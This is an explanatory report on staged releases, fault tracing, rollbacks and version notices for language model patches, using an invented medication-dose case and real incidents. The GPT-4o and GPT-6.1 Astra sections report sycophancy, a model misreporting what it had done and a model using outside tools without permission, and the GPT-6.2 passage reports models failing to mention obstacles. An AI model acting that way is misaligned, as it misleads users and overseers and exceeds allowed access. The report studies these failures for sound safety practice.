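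Recognising a case doesn't prove that the patch caused it. Suppose that the old version causes the harm once in 50,000 conversations and the patch doubles the rate. In a five-day canary with 1% of traffic, the team would expect 20 cases, compared with 10 at the old rate. If it stopped the release at 16 or more, it would have an 84% chance of catching the increase and a 5% chance of stopping a harmless patch. After only one day, it would expect about four cases compared with two, which is too few to tell whether the rate had risen.

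Canaries are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. The rejected dose-1 adapter declined to explain label instructions in about 4% of medication questions. The invented service receives 200,000 dosage questions a week, so a 1% canary would receive about 286 a day, and at the same rate the adapter would needlessly refuse about 11 of them on the first day. But a harm that occurs once in 5 million conversations would happen twice a day after full release, and a week-long 1% canary would have only a 13% chance of including even one case.

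### Setting the stop conditions

If a team sees its results before deciding what counts as a bad one, it can nearly always find a reason to continue. The medication-dose team therefore writes its limits into the change record before the first stage begins. The values below are invented.

| Stage | Who sees patched answers | Length | Stop if | Move on only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | 400 employees | 5 days | A feature breaks, or any child's dose is unsafe | Staff have asked 300 set dosage questions |
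| Shadow | Nobody | 2 days | The rise in refusals could exceed the agreed margin | Reviewers have read 200 pairs of answers that differ |
| Canary | 1% of users | 7 days | Five doses are unsafe, or one for a child | Pharmacists have read every dosage answer |
| Soak | 10% of users | 7 days | Complaints about medicine answers are 50% above the old version's | Nothing else has changed for the whole week |
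| Full release | Everyone | No end date | Weekly samples exceed the canary's limits | |

The canary's limit is five unsafe doses because the patch still has a known fault in answers for people who take several medicines. If the patch prevents 90% of the unsafe answers, as the team hopes, a week of 1% traffic would contain about one unsafe answer. A rule that stopped the release at the first unsafe dose would have a 63% chance of stopping a patch that was working as expected, compared with under 1% for a limit of five. If the patch did nothing, the canary would contain about ten unsafe answers, and the limit would stop the release 97% of the time. The team saw no unsafe doses for children in its final test, so even one in the canary would be unexpected and need an explanation.

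Checking the results every day also causes false alarms. If the team applies the usual 5% test to its accumulated results once a day for ten days, it has about a 19% chance of at least one alarm even when the patch changes nothing. The team can use a stricter threshold for each daily check. It can also pause the expansion on a weak signal while people read the answers, and withdraw the patch only on a strong one.

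The canary is unlikely to show that the patch is better than the temporary prompt line. Users outside the canary still have that line, which prevents about 70% of the unsafe answers. In a week, a group of them as large as the canary would receive about three unsafe doses, compared with one under the patch. Chance could easily produce that gap. If the canary covered 10% of users, the figures would be about 30 and 10, a convincing difference, but pharmacists would have to check some 40,000 answers or rely on a judge model to select the suspicious ones.

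Each stage delays the full release, which allows more unsafe answers. This three-week schedule would let through about 590 that an immediate full release would have prevented, or about 2,600 without the temporary prompt line. The team could avoid 58 of the 590 by running the shadow test during staff use, since neither depends on the other. It could also shorten the soak period if the canary produced no unexpected results, provided it had written down that option beforehand.

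### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented failure of a staged release involved a common fault, which a canary release ought to catch. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also noticed that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

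The company had four kinds of evidence before the launch:

- **Offline tests**, which staff run without users, generally looked good.
- **An A/B test**, in which a small number of users received the new model so that OpenAI could compare the two versions, suggested that people liked it.
- **Expert testers** did not specifically report sycophancy. Some disliked the change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off.
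- **Safety tests** concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' doubts. It launched the model, and later called that "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout begins |
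| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| 25 to 27 April | Staff monitor early use and feedback, and by Sunday see that the model is misbehaving |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | A full return to the previous version begins, and takes about 24 hours |

A larger trial would not have helped. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, so a trial of even 0.1% would have involved half a million people, many of whom must have received flattering answers. But OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so the fault improved the results that should have exposed it. In terms of the canary calculation, the chance of recognising a case was close to zero even though there were plenty of cases.

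A slower rollout might have helped. OpenAI went from first release to full release in about a day and did its closest monitoring after everyone had the update. If it had held the release at 1% during that monitoring, the same complaints would probably have come from far fewer people. OpenAI would still have had to give those complaints more weight than a favourable average. In its first statement, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

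This was a broad personality update with new post-training, so it is weak evidence of how often a narrow safety patch will go wrong. But the measurement problem applies to narrow patches too. If the medication-dose patch made the model more confident and less accurate about drug interactions, users might rate it more highly, and a stop condition based on ratings would never trigger.

#### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

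OpenAI promised six changes to its process on 2 May 2025. Its later safety documents offer some evidence on whether it made them. One such document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers an update from 7 October 2026 and includes tests of hallucinations, mental health conversations and deceptive interactions with users.

| Promise | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Let behaviour problems such as deception block a launch, even without precise measurements | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly over deception, but it had poor test results to go on |
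| Sometimes add an "alpha" trial for users who volunteer | Unclear |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Outsiders can't easily check this |
| Improve offline tests and A/B tests | Offline tests now cover more kinds of behaviour; changes to A/B tests are unclear |
| Test more thoroughly against the Model Spec, its public rules for model behaviour | Safety cards now include tests of whether models obey restrictions and warnings |
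| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Largely kept, through regular release notes and separate safety cards for some updates |

OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Sycophancy does not appear in the headings on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, although another test could cover it.

The clearest progress is in disclosure and the range of tests. The first promise bears most directly on the April decision. A company fully keeps that promise only when it stops a launch because experienced testers are worried, even though the numbers look good, and outsiders would rarely hear about such a case.

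### GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

By contrast, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company made the decision on 28 September, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

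News reports disagreed about whether the decision was final. Beaumont (2026) called it a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, while Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release the model. According to Zeff, the company intended to work on the safety of future models instead. OpenAI did not withhold every model in the series. On 26 October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

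The regression seems to have come with an improvement that OpenAI wanted. Jain told Beaumont that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. She said the difficulty was finding the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*).

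Stopping at this point protected every customer, whereas OpenAI stopped the GPT-4o update only after the whole public had it. But the 2026 decision was easier in one respect, because the model scored poorly on the alignment tests themselves. In 2025 the tests looked good, and only some testers' impressions suggested a problem. The 2026 case therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do if it faced the 2025 choice again.

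In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. The GPT-4o launch supports that worry because the same company weighed the evidence and chose wrongly. But requiring outside approval for every small patch would be slow and would leave known faults in place. It would be more practical for an outside body to set or check the stop conditions in advance and leave daily decisions to the provider.

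Such conditions would also make OpenAI's next decision easier to judge. In November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra even though the model failed more often to mention obstacles. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, had the same weakness, though both models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI had also found that both were easier to jailbreak, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Failing to mention an obstacle is similar to the dishonesty that was part of the reason OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The regression in the GPT-6.2 models may have been much smaller, and extra instructions in Codex reduced it. But Jain's statement in September referred to a "bar" without giving a number, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it held the two releases to the same standard.

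## Finding the cause of a fault and rolling back

Suppose that dose-2 passes every stage and all users have it. Three weeks later, complaints about medicine answers begin to rise. The cause may be the patch or anything else the company has changed since. "Effective Troubleshooting", a chapter in Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, tells engineers to limit the harm and save the logs they will need before they look for the cause. A provider can limit the harm quickly only if it already knows how to undo each of its changes. To fix the fault permanently, it also has to find the change that caused it.

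### Tracing a fault

The team first needs to reproduce the fault on the exact version the user had. They look up the version's root hash in the server log and load the same weights, system prompt, filters and software. A staff build is a poor substitute because it often has extra features switched on that may hide the fault. The team also has to run the failing prompt many times, since the fault may appear in only a few answers.

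Next, the team lists every change in the period before the complaints. Google's engineers find that a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it, such as a new configuration or a different kind of traffic. The list therefore has to cover changes to every layer of the serving stack, including those made by other teams, as well as any shift in what users ask.

If the list is short, the team can remove one change at a time and rerun the failing prompts. If removing a change makes the fault disappear and restoring it brings the fault back, that change is at least part of the cause.

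When the list of changes is long, the team can search it by bisection, as MGit does with model families. Git's command for this, `git bisect`, needs one version that works and one that doesn't. Each test rules out half of the remaining changes, so the team can find one bad change among 64 with six tests.

With a language model, each test in the search can give the wrong result. Suppose a change raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts from 3% to 6%. If the team runs 100 prompts per version, it will misjudge a version about a quarter of the time, and a six-step search will find the right change only about one time in five. With 1,000 prompts per version, the error rate falls to about 1% per step, and the search succeeds about 94% of the time.

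#### How overlapping changes mislead

Both methods assume that one change caused the fault. If two changes are involved, removing them one at a time can give a misleading result.

| How changes A and B cause the fault | Remove only A | Remove only B | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough by itself | Fault remains | Fault remains | Clearing both |
| Only the two together cause it | Fault disappears | Fault disappears | Blaming whichever the team tested first |

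Testing every combination would avoid these mistakes, but three changes have eight combinations and ten have 1,024.

Bisection also works only if the history goes from good to bad once. Suppose one fault starts in March and ends in early April, and another starts in mid-April. A search that tests a version from between them will find it working normally, move on to later versions, and identify only the April change. If the two faults affect different users, the complaints may describe different problems.

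### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic ran into most of these difficulties with its coding agent, Claude Code. Its postmortem of 23 April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces more than a month of complaints to three separate changes. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

| Change | Introduced | Undone | Who noticed it |
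|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Users who kept the default |
| Clearing old reasoning, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | Users who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Users of three models, including the new Opus 4.7 |

Claude Code's effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its tests had shown that medium gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium, and the company eventually restored the higher default.

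The caching bug came from an attempt to save users money. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can later see why it made each edit. Servers also keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, to make the next request cheaper, but they discard it after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, the server had to process the whole conversation again, so Anthropic decided to shorten it by removing old reasoning once. The bug made the software remove it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The repeated removals also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

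Anthropic introduced the word limits because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. The limits were 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 for final answers, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits.

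#### Why the search took so long

The effort setting change and the caching bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. After Anthropic restored the effort setting, people with the caching bug still had a faulty product for three more days. From 10 April, users who had installed the fix had none of the three problems until the word limits took effect six days later. A plot of complaints over time would therefore not have shown a single starting point.

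Anthropic immediately confirmed that the API and the software that runs the model were unaffected. But when it began looking into reports of problems in early March, it couldn't at first tell them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug especially hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, tested how servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested a public build. To reproduce the bug, testers therefore needed the same version and experimental settings as the affected users, and a session that had been idle for an hour.

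The bug had already passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check individual components), end-to-end tests and use by staff. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This result is weak evidence that automated review would have prevented the incident, because it covers only one known bug and Anthropic does not say how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

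The 3% result is also less certain than it looks, because Anthropic ran several evaluations and reports the one whose score fell, without a margin of error. If a model passed 70% of tasks under the old prompt and 67% under the new one, a team would need about 3,800 independent tasks with each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, though fewer if it ran both prompts on the same tasks. Withdrawing the limits was still sensible, since they were only a few words in the prompt and the downside of removing them was longer answers.

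#### Outside evidence and new controls

Users did some of the tracing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from reading the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both findings fit Anthropic's explanation, but an audit of one set of sessions can't separate the effects of the three changes.

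InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user found brevity instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the word limits. The phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", differ from the line Anthropic withdrew, so they may be older instructions that were never part of the reversal. A published hash of each live prompt would have helped settle the question.

Anthropic promised several new controls:

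- More staff will use the exact public build.
- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and staff will continue to test the effect of individual lines.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the model less capable will get a soak period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

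These measures would have tested the word limits much more rigorously. They would have helped less with the caching bug, because the change that introduced it was meant to save money and didn't look like it could affect capability. A test that left a session idle for an hour and then continued it for ten turns would have been more likely to catch the bug.

### Claude's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic had published a similar account seven months earlier. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes faults in the servers that run Claude. Anthropic uses NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, and also offers Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

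#### The routing fault

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's software began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

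The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Suppose 1% of requests are misrouted. If each request is routed independently, a session of 50 messages has a 39% chance of including at least one bad answer, and many users notice an occasional lapse. If routing is sticky, about 1% of sessions are bad throughout and the rest are fine. Some users then insist that the model has become much worse, while most see no change.

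Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix took longer to reach its cloud partners. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* reports that the rollout finished on 16 September on Google's Vertex AI and 18 September on Amazon Bedrock. The fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

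#### Corrupted output and missing tokens

A second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic restored the old setting. The company has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

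The third fault was much harder to find. To pick the next token, Claude's software considers only the most likely candidates, and it used a fast approximate search to find them. Anthropic had accepted that the search might make mistakes among the least likely tokens. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, could make the search drop the most likely token.

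A workaround for a related problem had been hiding the faulty search. Anthropic added it in December 2024 because some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most likely. In late August 2025, engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem, and this exposed the faulty search. Its effects depended on which other operations ran nearby and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

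Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and restored the earlier code on 4 September, then did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, although it had not been able to reproduce the fault there. A team can reasonably undo a change before proving that it caused a fault, if undoing it takes little effort and doesn't bring back a worse problem. The lasting fix used an exact search and higher-precision arithmetic, which made the servers slightly less efficient.

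#### What delayed the repairs

The routing fault lasted 30 days on Anthropic's own service. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* describes a routing mistake in June 2025 that sent requests to a server unable to answer them. Engineers corrected the mistake after 13 minutes. In July 2026, OpenAI took about 40 minutes to reverse another traffic change. Requests failed outright in both OpenAI cases, so ordinary monitoring could detect the problem. During Anthropic's fault, Claude's servers kept returning fluent answers, though some were worse than usual.

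Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls prevented engineers from reading most of the conversations where users had seen the problem. The company also had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes, so nobody immediately linked the jump in complaints on 29 August to that day's traffic change.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident page for customers, listed two faults as resolved on 9 September. Three days later, the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. A team should therefore check every model and platform that shares a faulty component before it closes an incident.

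Anthropic now runs quality evaluations continuously on its live servers. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company relied too much on evaluations and should have had unit tests. That criticism is fair for the faulty search, because the search has an exact right answer. A program can check whether the results include the most likely token without judging any prose. But a test of the search alone might still have passed, because the bug depended on the surrounding operations, so the check would need to run inside the complete serving stack.

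Neither incident involved a safety patch, and Anthropic doesn't report any harmful answers as a result. They are still relevant because they show that a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. A separate adapter is particularly exposed to routing faults, because server software has to attach it to each request. If 0.8% of the invented company's 200,000 weekly dosage questions reached servers without dose-2, those 1,600 questions would produce about eight unsafe answers a week, compared with about one from the patched model. Complaints would hardly reveal the increase. The server log would reveal the fault only if each server computes the hash of the files it has actually loaded, because a log of the intended version would look normal.

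### Undoing each form of patch

Once the team knows which change to undo, the work depends on the form of that change.

| Form of the change | How to undo it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New snapshot behind an alias | Point the alias at the old snapshot | Developers who named the new snapshot directly stay on it |
| Separate adapter or prefix | Stop attaching it | Some servers miss the instruction |
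| System prompt or filter | Restore the earlier text or rule | An old file may lack later additions |
| Merged or retrained weights | Load the stored copy of the old weights | Every server needs the full files and time to load them |
| Serving software | Reinstall the previous build | The old build may not accept the current settings |

Repointing an alias or detaching an adapter can take minutes if the old version is still running. Replacing weights across a large service takes longer, and OpenAI needed about 24 hours to return all its users to the earlier GPT-4o.

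Restoring an old system prompt can remove safeguards added since that version. Suppose the company added a line about medicine doses on Monday and a line about self-harm on Wednesday. If staff respond to a fault in Monday's line by restoring the previous Friday's file, they also remove Wednesday's safeguard. They should instead delete only the faulty line and treat the result as a new version, with its own root hash and a quick test. Old instructions can also do serious harm if they return, as happened with Grok in July 2025 after a code update revived them.

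After any rollback, the team should rerun the failing prompts and confirm the root hash on every group of servers. If the fault is still there, either the rollback is incomplete or the team blamed the wrong change.

#### Why subtracting an adapter is unsafe

If a team merged its adapter and kept no copy of the original weights, subtracting the adapter may not restore them exactly. The subtraction would work in exact arithmetic, but many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, and each operation rounds the result to the nearest number the format can hold.

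Take a weight of 0.12353515625, which bfloat16 can store exactly, and an adapter that adds 0.002 to it:

1. The exact sum is 0.12553515625. Just above 0.125, the format can hold only 0.125, 0.1259765625 and so on, so the software stores 0.1259765625.
2. Subtracting 0.002 gives 0.1239765625. Below 0.125 the available numbers are twice as close together, and the nearest is 0.1240234375.

The team gets back 0.1240234375 instead of 0.12353515625. The error is about a quarter of the change it was trying to remove.

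Many weights will return to their exact original values, and the errors in the others may have little effect on the model's answers. But the medication-dose adapter changes 64 matrices with about 1.07 billion entries in total, and nobody has tested the resulting model. Higher-precision arithmetic doesn't help if the merged weights were already rounded to bfloat16, because that rounding discarded the information.

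Merging can also lose part of a patch to rounding. If the adapter had added 0.0002 to the same weight, the sum would have rounded back to 0.12353515625, leaving the weight unchanged. A merged patch can therefore be slightly weaker than the separate adapter that the team tested, so it needs its own tests.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes the answers that a provider's servers give from then on, but not the copies and records that the faulty version has already left behind.

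Downloaded weights stay wherever people have saved them. If the company had published the patched model for others to run, it could mark that version as withdrawn and offer a replacement, but it couldn't make anyone install the replacement.

Moving the public alias back to an earlier version does not fix models that customers have fine-tuned from the patched one. If a clinic trained the patched model on its own leaflets, the resulting model contains the patch's fault mixed with the clinic's data. The company can use its lineage records to find such models, test them, and ask customers to retrain from a corrected base.

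Saved conversations still contain the faulty answers after a rollback. If a parent reopens a chat in which the faulty model gave the wrong dose, the restored model receives that dose as part of its input and may repeat it. The company could add a warning to affected chats or leave the old answer out of the input.

An agent's memory lasts even longer. Some agents save notes for later use, and a note such as "user's son takes 15 ml" doesn't show which model version chose the dose. If the software stores the model version's root hash with each note, the company can find and delete every note from the faulty version. Otherwise, it has to search the notes for anything that looks like a dose.

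Agents also change things outside the conversation, and a rollback doesn't undo those changes. Any code that Claude wrote while it was losing its earlier reasoning stayed in users' projects after Anthropic fixed the bug. Similarly, a child who has already received the wrong dose still needs medical help after a rollback.

### Rolling back a safety patch

OpenAI could roll back its GPT-4o update with little downside because the update had not fixed a dangerous fault. Withdrawing a safety patch is harder, since it restores the behaviour the patch was meant to stop.

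*Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues on how Google prepares for failures, compares two extreme rollback policies. If a system allows a return to any old version, each rollback may reopen a known security hole, but if it forbids all rollbacks, engineers who ship a bad update have to wait for a new one to fix it. The chapter recommends compromises, such as a deny list of versions that nobody may restore, or a minimum version number.

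MITRE, a US research organisation, describes a method for device software that keeps the old version available until the manufacturer confirms that the new one has no known faults. The device blocks rollback only after that confirmation, so an attacker can restore the vulnerable old version in the meantime.

The medication-dose company could follow the same pattern. During the staged release, it keeps the September model ready for rollback. Once the soak period ends without trouble, it puts the unmodified September model on the deny list. The approved fallback is then the September model with the temporary dosage line, which prevents about 70% of the unsafe doses. Because the on-call engineer may return to any approved version without asking, this change prevents them from restoring the full fault by accident.

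#### A worked choice

The team traces the complaints at the start of this section to dose-2, which wrongly tells people who take blood thinners that a common painkiller is safe for them about 60 times a day (all numbers are again invented). These answers don't mention a dose, so the pharmacists who read every dosage answer in the canary never saw them. The September model doesn't make this mistake, but without any safeguard it gives about 143 unsafe doses a day.

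The team estimates that a filter on answers mentioning both kinds of medicine would block 80% of the new errors. Training, testing and releasing a corrected adapter, dose-3, would take ten days.

| Choice | Unsafe doses a day | Blood-thinner errors a day | Total over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave dose-2 as it is | 14 | 60 | 740 |
| Return to the original September model | 143 | 0 | 1,430 |
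| Return to September with the dosage line | 43 | 0 | 430 |
| Keep dose-2 and add the filter | 14 | 12 | 260 |

Full rollback, the standard response to a bad release, is the worst choice here because it would nearly double the number of dangerous answers. The filter works best, and the team can have it running within an hour. The team then rolls forward, which means fixing the fault with a further change. It corrects the training answers that left out blood thinners, then trains dose-3. The filter stays on until dose-3 has passed its own canary and a second person has approved removing the filter.

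This ranking depends on how many of the new errors the filter blocks and how serious those errors are. The filter beats the fallback, the September model with the dosage line, only if it blocks more than about 52% of them. If the team considers one blood-thinner error as harmful as three unsafe doses, the filter's daily total becomes 50 and the fallback, at 43, is better. A team that can't measure the filter's success within the hour should start with the fallback and bring dose-2 back once it has a working filter.

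The fallback is also the better choice when nobody yet understands the fault, because a filter can block only errors that someone has described. If the first reports concerned several unrelated medicines, the team wouldn't know what to filter. It would know how the September model behaves with the dosage line, because all users had that combination for weeks.

Rolling forward has its own risk, since dose-3 is a new patch made in a hurry. Joyner and colleagues recommend putting an emergency release through the normal release system at a higher speed, so that engineers don't depend on a separate system they have hardly used. For dose-3, the company could shorten each stage but keep the full test suite and add questions about blood thinners to it.

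### Rehearsing the rollback

A rollback plan may fail the first time anyone uses it. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) describes a 2016 YouTube outage during which Google's engineers tried a risky way of reducing server load. The attempt didn't fix the outage, and it set off a chain of further failures. Walcer and colleagues advise teams to test recovery methods in advance and to match the risk of a remedy to the severity of the problem.

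They also recommend that the team identify a "big red button", a simple action that reverses a change, before making the change. An engineer at Google once prevented a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a harmful change could spread from it. For the medication-dose patch, the button would be one command that both detaches the adapter and adds the dosage line. If these were separate commands, someone under pressure might run only the first.

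The company can rehearse the rollback on servers that only staff use, so that no parent receives an unsafe dose during the exercise. Someone who didn't build the patch should run the command from the written instructions while a colleague times it. The team then checks that every server reports the fallback's root hash. After that, the team runs 50 dosage questions and restores dose-2.

A rehearsal may show that the on-call engineer lacks permission to run the command, that some servers keep using a saved copy of the old prompt, or that the September model no longer loads because the inference software has changed. The last problem can appear after a successful rehearsal, so the team should rehearse again after each major update to the serving stack. It should also practise rolling forward by sending a harmless change through the fast release route. In the blood-thinner example, about 12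 more errors get past the filter for each extra day before dose-3 arrives.

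## Telling users and regulators what changed

By the time dose-3 replaces dose-2, the invented company's users have received answers from five versions of the system: the September model, the September model with the dosage line, dose-2, dose-2 with the blood-thinner filter, and dose-3. Developers who tested their apps on one version need to know when they are using another. People who take blood thinners and acted on dose-2's advice need to know about the change even more urgently.

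### What the main providers promise

Providers make their firmest promises to developers, who use models through an API and choose a version by name. The table lists the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for these developers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that stay fixed | Dated snapshots | Every model ID, with or without a date | "Stable" models, which "usually don't change" |
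| Names that move | "chat-latest", updated regularly | Short aliases for models before the 4.6 generation | "Latest" aliases, after two weeks' notice by email |
| Minimum notice of retirement | Six months; three for specialised variants; as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days | Two weeks for previews |

Anthropic makes the strictest promise about weights. It says it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, so it would have to release a patched model under a new ID. Google says only that stable models "usually" don't change, so it could patch one in place.

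The notice periods cover the removal of a version. None of the three companies promises in its terms to give warning before changing a filter or a router, although either change can alter answers overnight. OpenAI also reserves the right to retire a model faster if safety or compliance concerns require it.

OpenAI does not always seem to keep to its own minimum notice period. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4.1 and two GPT-4o snapshots would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. It gives no safety or compliance reason in its schedule. The shorter notice would fit its policy only if it does not count these as generally available models.

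Anthropic gives less notice before retiring a model but guarantees availability for longer. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and retired it on 30 November. But it has promised not to retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. A developer could therefore keep using the same weights for at least a year, even if Anthropic finds a fault in them during that time.

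#### What people learn about an update

Chat app users get less warning than developers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had removed the model once before, when GPT-5 came out, and restored it after some paying users said they needed more time. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models.

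Since promising in 2025 to announce even subtle updates, OpenAI has published regular release notes, but their timing and detail vary. It announced the October 2025 mental health update on the day the rollout began and published the test scores 24 days later. It did not list the accidental cut in GPT-5.2's thinking time until it announced the repair, 25 days after the cut. Until then, anyone comparing the model's answers could not know that a setting had changed.

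Some release notes give a reason for a change but little else. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. OpenAI did not describe the content or say how much the flags had risen. The changelog entries for "chat-latest" in June, August and October 2026 give even less detail. They record that the alias moved but not how the answers changed, though a separate safety card covers an update from the same day as the October entry.

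### Fixed versions and known faults

Customers have good reasons to want a version that never changes. Sheng and Lu's tests showed that a better model can fail many questions that its predecessor answered correctly, and a developer may have built an app around those answers. Researchers need to repeat experiments on the same model. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of the fast GPT-5 chat model whose behaviour "won't change out from under published results". The user did not mind OpenAI keeping the model's built-in system prompt secret, as long as it stayed the same.

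A company that promises never to change a version also leaves that version's faults in place. Suppose a fifth of the invented company's 200,000 weekly dosage questions come through apps fixed to the original September snapshot. If 0.5% of the answers recommend an unsafe dose, those apps pass on 200 such answers a week. The table shows how many would reach users before the company removes the snapshot, and how many would if a filter on every version blocked half of them.

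| Notice period | Unsafe doses | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 400 | 200 |
| 60 days | About 1,700 | About 860 |
| Six months | 5,200 | 2,600 |

The real totals would be lower because some developers would switch before the deadline. But developers who never read the notice would not switch, and their users are the hardest for the company to warn.

Forcing everyone onto the patched model at once would avoid these doses but cause other harm. Suppose a pharmacy's app works only if every answer begins with a number. The patched model asks for a child's age and weight first, so the app might show an error to every parent who uses it. A notice period gives the pharmacy time to find the problem in testing.

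A separately versioned filter is a reasonable compromise. The company leaves the September weights unchanged and applies the filter to every version on the day it finds the fault. The filter changes only the answers it blocks, so most stay the same. Developers can then have a month or two to test the patched model before the company retires the old snapshot.

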